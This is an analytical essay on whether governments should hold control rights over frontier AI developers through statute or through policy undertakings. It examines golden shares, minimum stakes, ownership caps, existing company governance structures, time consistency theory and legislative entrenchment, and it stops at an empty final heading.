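# Government control rights over strategic AI companies: statute or policy undertaking

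## The question and the background it needs

A control right is a power that a government holds over a company beyond the regulation every firm in its industry faces. It usually takes one of three forms. A golden share lets its holder veto specified company decisions, whatever the share is worth. A minimum stake requires the state's holding to stay at or above a set percentage. An ownership cap limits the shares or votes that one investor, or all foreign investors together, may hold. States have used these powers over oil companies, airports and arms makers. In 2026 American politicians began to discuss public stakes in frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

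A state may want a lasting say over a strategic AI company, for example to block its sale to a foreign buyer or to stop it from moving its model weights abroad. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. Should the legislature put that power in law, or may the executive hold it by agreement with the company? An act of the legislature takes votes and often months, but it stays in force after the government that wanted it has left office. An agreement can be ready in weeks, but the officials who signed it, or their successors, can give it up about as fast, perhaps in exchange for something they want more. If the legislature puts the wrong power in law, however, it has to repeat the whole procedure to correct it, which is a real drawback because AI changes quickly.

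The question became a current policy issue in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 2 June that would take half the stock of the largest AI firms as a tax, and three days later President Trump said that the government might take stakes in them, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). By early July OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times report that Avcioglu summarised in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (2026).

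Some people accept a government stake in AI companies but reject government control over them. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues for a passive public holding with capped or suspended votes, and wants safety rules to come from general laws that independent regulators enforce. Senator Angus King objects even to the stake. He told Chalfant (2026), for *Government stakes in AI*, that a government has a built-in conflict of interest when it weighs a rule that would cut the profits of a company it partly owns. Both objections count against a control right in any legal form, so the choice between statute and agreement matters only to someone who has decided that the state needs more than regulation, and that need is not obvious. Avcioglu reported that Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models in June 2026 to comply with an export control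 directive, and the government did not need a share in the company to get that result.

### Shares, directors and the charter

A share usually carries a vote and a claim on the company's money, but the two need not be in proportion. Alphabet, the parent of Google, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. In April 2026 its co-founder Larry Page held 389 million Class B shares. These were under 6% of the voting shares but gave him 27.4% of the votes, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

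Shareholders elect the directors but do not run the company. The board appoints the chief executive and has final authority over the business, including whether to train or release a model. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, for example, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting to be elected. Whoever can elect most of the board therefore controls the company in the long run, but may have no part in a given decision.

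The charter is the company's founding document, which Delaware lawyers call the certificate of incorporation. It sets out the classes of share and the rights of each. The bylaws rank below the charter and cover matters such as meetings. The board's own policies rank below the bylaws, and the board can change them whenever it likes. Changing the charter is harder because under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, the board ordinarily has to propose the amendment and the holders of a majority of all votes have to approve it. If the change would harm the special rights of one class of share, that class also votes separately.

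This last rule can make a single share powerful. If a share is the only one in its class, its owner holds the only vote in the class, so no amendment can remove the share's special rights without the owner's consent. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how Anthropic used this device for a private body when it amended its charter to create Class T stock. A government with a golden share would rely on the same device. Many American companies can create such a share more easily because their charters reserve a block of preferred shares whose terms the board may set without another shareholder vote.

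### Statute, policy undertaking and entrenchment

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, a bill becomes a statute when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each house override a veto. Repealing a statute takes the same steps.

A policy undertaking is a promise about control, made by a government or a company, that is not set out in statute. Some undertakings are only statements, which the government or company can withdraw by making another statement. Others are contracts, which let the other party sue over a breach, though both parties can agree to end them at any time.

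OpenAI's recent history has an example of each. The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles, not a charter in the company-law sense. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its new for-profit company adopt these principles. Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), welcomed that but noted that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

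The attorneys general put their 20 conditions into memoranda of understanding with OpenAI. One condition requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow its nonprofit's rights over the company. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI risks legal action if it disregards these terms. So the state already has some influence over a frontier developer by agreement. No legislature voted on the terms, but the attorneys general had bargaining power because existing law put charities under their supervision.

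Provisions in a company's charter, which are neither statutes nor bare promises, bind the company until the people with the necessary votes change them. A legislature can also override them.

A government entrenches a rule, in the loose sense, when it makes the rule harder to change than ordinary policy. Any statute does this, because a minister who could have reversed the policy by letter must now persuade a legislature. In the strict sense, an entrenched rule is harder to change than an ordinary statute. The US Constitution is entrenched in this sense, since an amendment ordinarily needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Congress cannot entrench an ordinary act this way, even by declaring it permanent, because the next Congress can repeal it by the usual process. Someone who asks Congress to "entrench" a golden share by passing an act can therefore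 be asking only for the loose kind. People arguing for legislation often rely on the strict sense to be persuasive, so it helps to check which one they mean.

### Who controls the frontier developers now

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. The Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' financial interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. The Foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. Those percentages have probably fallen since, because OpenAI closed a funding round in March 2026, and issuing new shares reduces the percentage held by any existing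 holder who does not buy enough of them (dilution). The Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

Accounts differ on whether only the Foundation can remove directors. Delaware's attorney general announced that the Foundation would have the sole power to appoint and remove them, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. But Not For Private Gain found in the corporate filings that a two-thirds vote of the Group's shareholders can also remove directors, though the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The second account is probably more reliable because the filings, unlike the announcement, have legal force.

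The Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, and a Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This arrangement is very close to what a government might want from a golden share, except that a private nonprofit holds the rights. Its weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. At the restructuring, only Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the Group's, and OpenAI undertook to add a second such director within a year. OpenAI has not listed its shares, and *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) puts a listing in 2027 at the earliest.

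Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the one Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders hold the one Class F share through a company named Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and all the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, and those votes also count in electing the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders together own only about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers.

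Anthropic designed the Trust for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, and would gain the power to elect a majority in stages, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust's security depends on the text of the charter, which has changed. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about the charter before the listing, concluded that the Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower the Trust in the meantime. The listing documents address the possibility that the Trust could lose that stock. If the stock passed to someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.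 This would protect the mission less than the Trust's power to elect a board majority, because the new holder could choose the people who decide what the provisions require.

Alphabet owns the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held 52.7% of the votes in April 2026, enough to elect the whole board if they agree.

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, holds a majority of the company's votes on his own. Shareholders who want Meta to adopt one vote per share put his voting power at more than 61% in a proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in an investor network's database. Meta's share counts roughly support their figure. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026. Class B shares carry ten votes each, according to another proposal in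 PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, so they make up 13% of the shares and just under 61% of the votes.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with the social network X, and the rocket company SpaceX then acquired the combined business, as Axios reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Control of xAI therefore now means control of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. SpaceX expected Musk to have about 83.6% of the votes after the offering, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). Musk also holds over 90% of the Class B shares, which elect a majority of the board as long as any of them exist. Only a Class B vote can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and pension fund overseers pointed out in a letter reported by Fortune (2026) that he would therefore have to vote against himself to be removed. SpaceX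 is a Texas corporation, so Texas law, not Delaware law, governs changes to its charter.

None of these structures includes a government shareholder with special rights, and ordinary shares would give a government little power. If the US government held Class A shares equal to 5% of all Meta's stock, the size of stake that OpenAI proposed, it would have about 2.3% of the votes. At Anthropic, it could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose a general vote to Founder LLC. To get a veto, the government would need a new class of share or a contract, and either would require the consent of those who already have control: Zuckerberg at Meta, Musk at SpaceX, the Foundation and the board it appoints at OpenAI, and at Anthropic both the founders and a board that the Trust mostly elects. Only legislation, new or existing, could impose a veto without their consent.

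## How golden shares, minimum stakes and ownership caps work

### Golden shares

The British government holds one special share in Rolls-Royce, which builds the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines. Under Rolls-Royce's articles of association (the British equivalent of a charter), the board needs a minister's written consent before the group disposes of a material part of either its nuclear business or the group's assets as a whole. A part is material if it accounts for at least 25% of net assets or of average profits over three years, or if it would sell for at least 25% of net asset value. The company also needs consent to wind itself up voluntarily or to change the articles that protect the share. Lawyers call decisions that need such consent reserved matters. The board makes all other decisions without consent, including most of its usual ones, such as setting prices or closing a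 factory.

The company must ask the minister for consent, and it may not go ahead if the minister doesn't answer. Rolls-Royce's articles make an exception for amendments to their definitions, which go through unless the minister objects within 20 business days. A ministry can therefore lose part of its protection by missing the deadline.

Some golden shares let the government object only after the company has acted. Belgium, for example, had strict time limits for opposing a disposal of core assets by the gas company Distrigaz, according to Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study for the European Commission. Objecting afterwards works for a pipeline, which stays in place while the minister decides, but it would work badly for model weights, because nobody can recall a copy that has left the country.

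A golden share is a negative right: its holder can stop a decision but cannot order one. The minister can refuse to let Rolls-Royce sell its reactor business but cannot make it build a reactor. The share carries no vote at shareholders' meetings, only a right to attend and speak. Similarly, a veto over releases could keep a new AI model off the market but could not make the developer withdraw a model already in use. The distinction blurs when the veto covers reductions. US Steel, for example, needs the US government's consent to reduce its capital investment, according to S&P Global (2025), which gives the government something close to the power to order spending.

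Governments that want to do more than veto decisions need additional rights. ECGI's *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* (2026) notes that many golden shares came with the power to appoint directors. In 2025, the Australian shipbuilder Austal gave the Australian government a veto over its defence subsidiary and an option to buy the subsidiary if control of Austal changes.

A government can also stop a deal by threatening to veto it. In May 1996 Britain announced that it would keep its golden shares in the electricity generators until competition was fully established, and merger talks between National Power and an American company ended at an early stage. The French government reportedly used the same threat to stop merger talks between the oil companies Elf Aquitaine and ENI, allegedly because it wanted a French buyer for Elf. Oxera, which collected these cases, warns that governments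 rarely publicise their use of such powers, so nobody can count the vetoes reliably.

The usual way around a golden share is to find a transaction that the list does not cover. BP took over Britoil in 1987–88 although the government held a golden share in it, allegedly because the share's terms were poorly drafted. Rolls-Royce's articles close several such gaps. They count connected sales as one, so the company cannot split a deal by selling 20% of its assets to the same buyer twice. Rolls-Royce can move assets freely between its own subsidiaries, but if a subsidiary then issues so many shares to an outsider that Rolls-Royce loses control of it, the articles treat the share issue as a disposal. The articles do not cover an outsider taking a large minority stake in the subsidiary, or two unconnected sales of 20% each.

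### Minimum stakes

A minimum stake gives the state only the votes that its shares carry, so its value depends on the voting threshold that it reaches.

A shareholder with more than half the votes can elect the board and pass ordinary resolutions. A smaller holding can still block decisions that need a supermajority. British companies need three-quarters of the votes cast to change their articles, so anyone with more than a quarter can stop a change. France requires two-thirds, so blocking a change takes just over a third. Germany's special law for Volkswagen lowered the company's blocking minority to 20%. Delaware sets no supermajority by default, but shares that are not voted count against a charter amendment, so a holder of 20% can block one if another 30% are not voted.

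France used a blocking minority at the carmaker Renault in April 2015. The board had proposed keeping one vote per share, which would have denied France the double votes that the new Florange law gave long-term shareholders. The government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, and the resolution failed, according to R Street, a think tank that opposes state stakes in AI companies. A 20% holder can block a two-thirds resolution alone only if less than 60% of votes are cast, so France also needed low turnout or allies. France used ordinary shares and a law that also applied to other listed companies, although R Street calls this a use of a golden share.

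The rule comes into play when the state wants to sell shares or the company wants to issue them. A law that only forbids the minister to sell leaves the second route open, because a new issue can dilute the state without any sale. The state's new stake follows from four numbers:

new stake = (sV + c) / (V + F)

Here s is the state's old stake, V the company's value before the funding round, F the money raised and c the state's contribution to it. Before the round, the state's shares are worth sV. The round adds F to the company's value and c to the value of the state's holding. The formula assumes that the new shares sell at the price implied by V. If they sell for less, the state loses more.

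Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. If a company worth that much raises another $100 billion, a state with a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion, will hold 42.6/952 of the company afterwards, or about 4.5%, unless it buys new shares. To keep its 5%, it must buy 5% of the new shares, for $5 billion. In general, the amount the state must spend, c, equals its percentage stake, s, times the amount raised, F, or c = sF.

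| Stake before the round | Stake after, if the state buys nothing | Cost of keeping the stake | What the state loses by buying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | $5 billion | No voting threshold |
| 26% | 23.3% | $26 billion | The block on three-quarters resolutions |
| 34% | 30.4% | $34 billion | The block on two-thirds resolutions |
| 51% | 45.6% | $51 billion | The majority |

A 51% stake is more fragile than it looks in the table, because a funding round of just over $17 billion, 2% of the company's value, is enough to end the majority. AI developers raise large amounts of money often, so a minimum stake set just above a threshold would repeatedly force the state to choose between buying more shares and blocking the sale. A government worried about safety might sometimes want to block a sale, but a rule based on percentages would do so at times unrelated to risk.

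The state can also demand free shares in every round, which shifts the cost to the other shareholders. In the same round, a free top-up of the 51% stake would transfer $51 billion of value from them to the state. Investors who expect that will offer less for the company.

The state can pay less for control by holding its shares through other entities. If it owns 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of the developer, it can control both with a 26% economic interest in the developer. In the $100 billion round, the holding company would still need $51 billion, but the state would pay $26 billion of that if the holding company's other investors paid the rest.

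Governments have widely used chains of ownership to control companies. In *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2008), Bortolotti and Faccio found that German public authorities directly held only 1.77% of the airline Lufthansa at the end of 1996, but controlled 50.7% of its votes when holdings through state-controlled banks, the railway and an investment company were included. They measured control through a chain by the smallest stake in it, so someone who owns half of a firm that owns 30% of another controls 30% of the second. A law that sets a minimum stake therefore has to state whether indirect holdings count.

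A minimum stake rule has to cover votes as well as shares. Otherwise the company can issue shares with ten votes each to its founders, and the state may keep 51% of the shares but lose its majority of the votes. The company can also get around the rule by moving its models and staff into a subsidiary and selling shares in it to investors. The state's percentage of the parent stays the same, but its claim on the business shrinks.

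### Ownership caps

An ownership cap restricts investors but not management. It applies when someone's holding passes the limit, and the company's directors usually enforce it. Because no official decides individual cases, a cap is more predictable than a rule that large purchases need a minister's approval.

At the arms maker BAE Systems, for example, no foreign person may have an interest in shares carrying more than 15% of the votes (*Articles of Association*, 2025). The directors must refuse to register a purchase that would break this limit. If they discover a breach later, they send a notice giving the holder at least 21 days to sell the excess. The shares named in the notice lose their votes on the day it is served. If the holder does not comply, the company sells the shares at the best price it can reasonably get and pays over the proceeds. The directors need not give reasons. Because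 the government holds a £1 special share, nobody can amend the cap without the minister's written consent.

A holder can exceed the limit without buying more shares. If BAE bought back and cancelled 1% of its shares, a foreign investor with 14.9% would end up with slightly more than 15%.

Suspending one investor's votes also raises the other shareholders' share of the votes that remain. Suppose an investor holds 25% under a 15% cap and loses the votes on the excess. Only 90% of the votes remain, and a founder with 46% of the original total now has 51% of them. A cap meant to stop one investor from gaining control can therefore give control to another. At a company such as Meta, whose founder already has a majority of the votes, a cap on new investors would make little difference.

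An investor could try to evade a cap by splitting a holding among allies. To prevent this, BAE Systems counts any agreement, formal or informal, that gives an investor influence over how someone else votes. An understanding that is not legally binding counts only if the parties have made commitments to each other. Two funds that each hold 14% and vote alike without any understanding between them stay within the rule. If reasonable enquiries do not establish whether someone has an interest, the directors may treat them as having one, which helps against investors who use nominees to conceal their holdings.

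Foreign investors can also get around the cap by buying through a domestic company. BAE treats a British company as foreign-controlled if foreigners hold more than 30% of its votes or make up at least a third of its directors. A foreign investor with 29% of a British company's votes and few seats on its board would not make that company foreign, so the cap would not limit how much of BAE the company could buy. A lower threshold would catch more of these arrangements, but it would also catch British companies that merely have many foreign shareholders.

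BAE's cap applies to each foreign investor separately, so seven unconnected foreigners could own the whole company without breaching it. An aggregate limit prevents this by counting all foreign holdings together, as Portugal did for several privatised companies until 2003. Such a limit is harder to run because the company needs a register of foreign-held shares, and a buyer cannot tell from its own purchase whether the total has passed the limit. The rule must also specify which foreigners have to sell first. BAE already has much of what it would need, since it keeps such a register and normally requires a declaration from every new holder.

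Some caps limit voting rights rather than ownership, so an investor may own 30% of the shares but vote only 15%. These caps interfere less with fundraising than ownership caps do, which might appeal to an AI developer that needs foreign capital. They don't limit other kinds of influence, such as a large investor's threat to withhold money from the next funding round.

### How often governments kept control, and what it cost

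Governments often kept control of the companies they privatised. Bortolotti and Faccio studied 141 companies in developed economies that governments had privatised through the stock market before 1997. At the end of 2000, the state was still the largest shareholder, directly or through other firms, in 30% of them. Including companies in which the state held a golden share raised the figure to 62.4%. Governments in common-law countries such as Britain tended to use golden shares, while those in civil-law countries tended to keep large stakes. Counting both methods, the two groups kept control about equally often.

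Their definition of a golden share is broad and includes ownership caps and even rules about where the headquarters must be. Among the 104 companies whose prospectuses they obtained, 62.5% had at least one such provision, but only 39% gave the state special powers such as a veto or a right to appoint directors. A third limited how much any investor could own, 24% capped votes and 12% limited foreign ownership. The figure for 2000 may also be too high, because their percentages imply the same total of 65 companies with golden shares in 1996 and in 2000. This suggests they carried the earlier data forward, although governments were giving up some of these rights. However, they also assumed that companies without an available prospectus had no golden share, which could make the figure too low.

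The best evidence on the effects of golden shares and ownership caps comes from British electricity and water companies. When the government privatised them, it used golden shares to protect a 15% cap on any shareholder's votes, and it gave up nearly all of these shares in early 1995. Oxera found that within two years, other firms had taken over or merged with all but one of the 12 regional electricity companies. The first electricity bid came in December 1994, over three months before the cap's protection ended, and the first bid for a large water company came two months after it ended. Smaller water companies, which had never had golden shares, attracted takeovers immediately after privatisation. So the caps did stop takeovers. They also cost shareholders the premium that a buyer pays, typically 20–40% above the market price in the studies that Oxera reviewed. A government that prevents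 a takeover cannot avoid this cost, because shareholders receive the premium only if the takeover happens.

It is much less clear that golden shares make companies perform worse. In a study that Oxera summarises, Anthony Boardman and Claude Laurin examined 99 privatised companies from several countries over 1980–1995. After adjusting for industry, country and other factors, they estimated that a golden share lowered three-year shareholder returns by 53 to 62 percentage points. They attributed this to incomplete transfer of control and uncertainty about when governments would use the share.

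An effect that large would wipe out most of the gain on a typical privatisation, but there are reasons to doubt it. British electricity and water companies had the highest returns in the sample, 116% and 76%, even though they had golden shares. About 90% of privatised British companies had them, so the comparison relies heavily on foreign companies and on the statistical adjustment. Governments also chose which companies got a golden share, and may have picked ones with worse prospects or more political interference of other kinds.

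Oxera's own comparison of six companies with similar firms elsewhere was inconclusive. Four did worse than their peers, at least in operating performance. The Portuguese cement maker Cimpor and the British airport operator BAA did better. BAA produced €227,000 of output per employee, compared with €125,000 at the other airports, though many of those were partly state-owned and BAA used more capital. Share prices did not clearly rise when courts or governments moved to abolish the rights, perhaps because investors had expected the change. But Cimpor's price jumped in 2000 when a bidder made an offer conditional on Portugal giving up its special rights. This again suggests that the main measurable cost is the lost takeover premium. Oxera did not try to measure what the public gained from the rights, such as secure energy supplies, so its results cannot show whether the rights were worth having.

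The evidence on ordinary state shareholdings is mixed. Boardman and Laurin found that companies in which the state kept more shares gave higher returns, and suggested that governments kept shares in the companies they knew would do well. R Street argues the opposite, blaming the German government's stake in Deutsche Telekom for slow broadband and contrasting Germany with Scandinavia. The contrast is weak, because the Norwegian and Swedish governments also kept large stakes in their national telecoms companies.

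## Where a control right is written down and who can undo it

A government can write the same veto into a minister's speech, a contract or a constitution. The veto is generally harder to remove from a contract than from a speech, and hardest to remove from a constitution. The company may want to escape the veto, and the government may want to trade it for something else. Some legal forms bind the company firmly but leave the government free to give up the veto.

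### Six legal forms

| Legal form | Who can change it | How fast | Who can go to court | Can the holder waive the right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial statement | The minister | The same day | Usually nobody | Yes, by ignoring the statement |
| Contract with the company | The two parties together | Days | The parties | Yes, usually by letter |
| Company charter | The board and shareholders, plus the government if it holds a protected class of share | Weeks | The shareholders, including the government | Yes, unless the charter or a statute forbids it |
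| Ordinary statute | The legislature | Days in some countries, months or years in others | Anyone to whom the law gives a right to sue | Only if the statute allows it |
| Statute with a supermajority or referendum clause | The legislature by the special vote, or the voters; perhaps also a bare majority | As for an ordinary statute, once the votes exist | As for an ordinary statute | Only if the statute allows it |
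| Constitution | The bodies named in its amendment procedure | Usually months or years | Anyone whose case the courts will hear | Only if the text allows it |

English courts sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise it made to a particular person or small group, but they usually let ministers change a general policy.

A contract lets the government hold a developer to its promises. If the developer is about to sell a laboratory without the consent it promised to obtain, the government can ask a court to stop the sale. But because the promise was made to the government, the government can also release the developer from it. People the sale would harm normally cannot sue, because they are not parties to the contract.

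A charter provision binds the company more tightly than a contract, because it limits the directors' authority and anyone dealing with the company can read it. But it places no additional limits on the government, whose officials can still consent to a transaction or give up their rights altogether, as British ministers did in 1989 when they waived their golden share in the carmaker Jaguar.

A statutory control right restrains the government only if the statute limits what officials may do. Suppose an act forbids a developer to move model weights abroad without a minister's consent. The minister can then allow any transfer, just as under a contract. If the act instead forbids the transfer outright, or lists conditions in which the minister must refuse, the minister can't allow a prohibited transfer unless the legislature amends the act. Whether the minister has discretion to waive the right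 can therefore matter more than whether the right is in a contract or a statute.

Even a ban without exceptions needs someone to enforce it. A person who sues in US federal court generally has to show a concrete injury of their own, so a citizen who is only worried about AI usually could not challenge an official's decision to allow a transfer. Congress can let more people sue, such as competitors, but only within constitutional limits.

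How long a statute takes to change depends on the country. New Zealand's Parliament can use a procedure called urgency to take a bill through several stages without the usual waiting periods. According to the New Zealand Law Society's *Review of Standing Orders* (2025), Parliament has used urgency even without any apparent justification, and the current Parliament could use it more than any of the previous five. In such a system, a government with a secure majority can repeal an act almost as fast as it can renegotiate a contract.

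A constitutional provision would last longest, but any mistakes in it would also be the hardest to correct. A definition of "frontier developer" based on today's training methods, for example, would be a poor choice for a constitution, because those methods may change and an ordinary vote could not update it.

### Why the best promise may be worth breaking later

A government may have reason to limit its own freedom to choose later, even though it will know more then than it does today. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that keeping this freedom can leave everyone worse off, because people act now on what they expect the government to do later. This can happen even when officials are competent and honest.

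One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. Once people have built houses there, however, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A ban on building would have prevented the houses and the expense, but a promise never to build dams would not have worked, because nobody would have believed it.

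The general version has two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, private parties make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. The first private decision depends on both policies, because people look ahead: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). The second also depends on what happened before: x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). By the second period x₁ is fixed, so an official who does what is best at that point chooses π₂ so that

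∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

An official who could settle the whole plan at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

This term is the effect of the expected later policy on what people do in the first period, multiplied by the value of that change to society. It is zero only if people do not respond to the expected policy or their response does not affect welfare. Otherwise the two officials choose different policies, and the one who chooses afresh in the second period does worse. The Nobel Prize (2004) committee called this the time consistency problem when it honoured the two economists.

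A golden share can raise the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to build its main computing site abroad, and that the move would do 3 units of harm to its home state's security. Once the developer has signed the contracts, a refusal would do the state 4 units of harm through lost investment and diplomatic trouble. The minister would then consent because that does less harm, and the developer, expecting this, signs. If the developer had believed that the minister could not consent, it would not have signed, and the state would have suffered no harm.

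The problem also arises when the state promises to hold back. Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies were avoiding investment in new sources of oil because they expected price controls. A tax on "excessive" profits leaves past investment unchanged, but people who expect more such taxes invest less. Investors in an AI developer could likewise fear that a government would use its veto to extract favours after they had invested. They would pay more for shares if they trusted the limits on the veto, so the limits need a credible legal form as much as the veto does.

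Kydland and Prescott proposed rules that would be simple enough for everyone to see when an official broke them, and slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested that Congress could legislate economic policy rules that would take effect only after two years. Two years would be too long for most decisions about AI, but the same idea would support a waiting period of, say, 60 days before a waiver takes effect.

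The time-consistency model also assumes that society agrees on what it wants. If a new government abandons a safety veto because it wants the foreign investment that its predecessor was trying to prevent, voters have changed the objective, which is not the kind of failure the model describes. Time consistency justifies protecting a policy against later temptation but not against later disagreement, and it is often hard to tell from outside which has occurred.

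#### Which forms are credible where

Telephone companies offer a good test of a government's commitment to its own rules because they cannot take their cables away if it forces prices down. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared privatised telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It found that the industry could perform satisfactorily under many regulatory procedures, provided that something restrained arbitrary action by officials. No single legal form was necessary, so judging a given country's commitment requires identifying which of its institutions actually restrain the government.

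British courts do much to hold the government to its commitments. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, noted that investment jumped although companies had no constitutional protection against the government. They attributed investors' confidence mainly to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, and also to several weaker supports that reinforced one another. In their account, the arrangement survives changes of regulators and ministers, but not necessarily a long-term change of government.

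A British government with a firm majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a statute if it wants to, whereas an American president needs Congress to do so. The case for legislation is therefore stronger in the United States than in Britain, at least if the worry is that the executive will give up the control right.

Britain's reliance on contracts protects investors better than the public. A telephone company that loses money when a minister breaks a promise has a reason and a right to sue. But if a minister waives a safety veto, the company has no reason to sue, and the people exposed to the risk have no contract to enforce.

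### Whether a legislature can bind its successors

The orthodox view is that a legislature cannot bind its successors. William Blackstone, the English jurist, wrote in 1765 that acts reducing the power of later parliaments do not bind them, because each parliament has the same absolute authority. American courts adopted the rule, although the US Constitution, unlike British law, limits what a legislature may do. In 1879 the Supreme Court held that a later Ohio legislature could move a county seat that an earlier statute had "permanently established" in the town of Canfield.

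*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) argues that courts and scholars should drop the rule against entrenchment. It describes an entrenching statute as having two parts. The first, P, sets a policy, such as a ban on bicycles in the park. The second, R, requires a two-thirds majority in both houses to repeal P.

If R, the clause that protects P, does not also protect itself, a simple majority can repeal R first and then P. Adding another clause to protect R doesn't help, because the majority can start by repealing that one. Posner and Vermeule's solution is a clause that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either P or the clause itself. This shows that entrenchment is logically possible, but not that anyone has to obey it.

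Posner and Vermeule's argument for letting legislatures bind their successors comes largely from commitment theory. A creditor may charge a government less interest if no future government can repudiate the debt by a simple majority. Legislators may also want to protect themselves from pressure they expect later, as members of Congress did when they let an outside commission choose which military bases to close. Posner and Vermeule accept that later legislators will know more, and that binding them makes it harder to use that knowledge. They think the balance between the benefits and this loss differs from case to case, so a general prohibition makes no sense.

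They also reject the usual legal arguments for the prohibition. One argument is that all legislatures have equal authority, but they reply that a rule allowing each legislature to bind the next also treats them equally. They add that Congress often passes acts with sunset clauses, which set an expiry date and so also shape what a later Congress inherits. As for tradition, the Acts of Union with Scotland (1706) and Ireland (1800) contained terms that Parliament intended to be permanent. Parliament later departed from some of these terms, but only after they had lasted longer than many constitutions.

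The comparison with sunset clauses is weaker than it looks, because a later majority can pass an expired act again by an ordinary vote but cannot repeal an entrenched act that way. Posner and Vermeule say that this reply assumes what it needs to prove, that a majority has a right to legislate. That may be so, but most people who accept elections would grant the assumption.

Roberts and Chemerinsky replied directly to Posner and Vermeule in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003), and other scholars argued that the original meaning of the Constitution forbids entrenchment. Much of this debate relied on examples such as a Congress that entrenches its position on abortion or the death penalty. These examples favour the orthodox view against entrenchment, because few people would trust their opponents with such a power. An entrenched veto over the foreign sale of an AI company sounds less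 alarming, but a court could not easily uphold it while striking down the others.

Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, says legal scholars have made little progress in resolving the conflict between stable law and majority rule. Current law matters more than this dispute to someone drafting a control right. The Supreme Court still treats the orthodox rule as settled, and Posner and Vermeule took no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes. Nobody could therefore rely on a two-thirds requirement, even if Congress wrote one into a golden share act.

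A weaker form of protection is a clause like the one in the National Emergencies Act, which provides that a later law overrides the Act only if it refers to the Act and declares that it overrides it. Congress can still repeal the Act by a simple majority, but courts should not infer a repeal from a vague clause in another bill. A similar provision would protect a golden share from quiet removal in a long spending act, provided that someone noticed the repeal clause before the vote.

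The Senate's own rules also protect existing statutes. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes, and another rule carries the Senate's rules over from one Congress to the next. In 2002, Posner and Vermeule could fairly call these two rules a classic entrenchment that later Senates had obeyed. In 2013 and 2017, simple majorities reinterpreted the 60-vote rule so that they could confirm nominees with fewer votes, and a majority could do the same for legislation. The budget process is already largely exempt from the 60-vote rule. A bill to sell the government's shares might go through that process because a sale raises money, but a bill to end a veto over model releases would fit it poorly.

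### New Zealand's 60% clause

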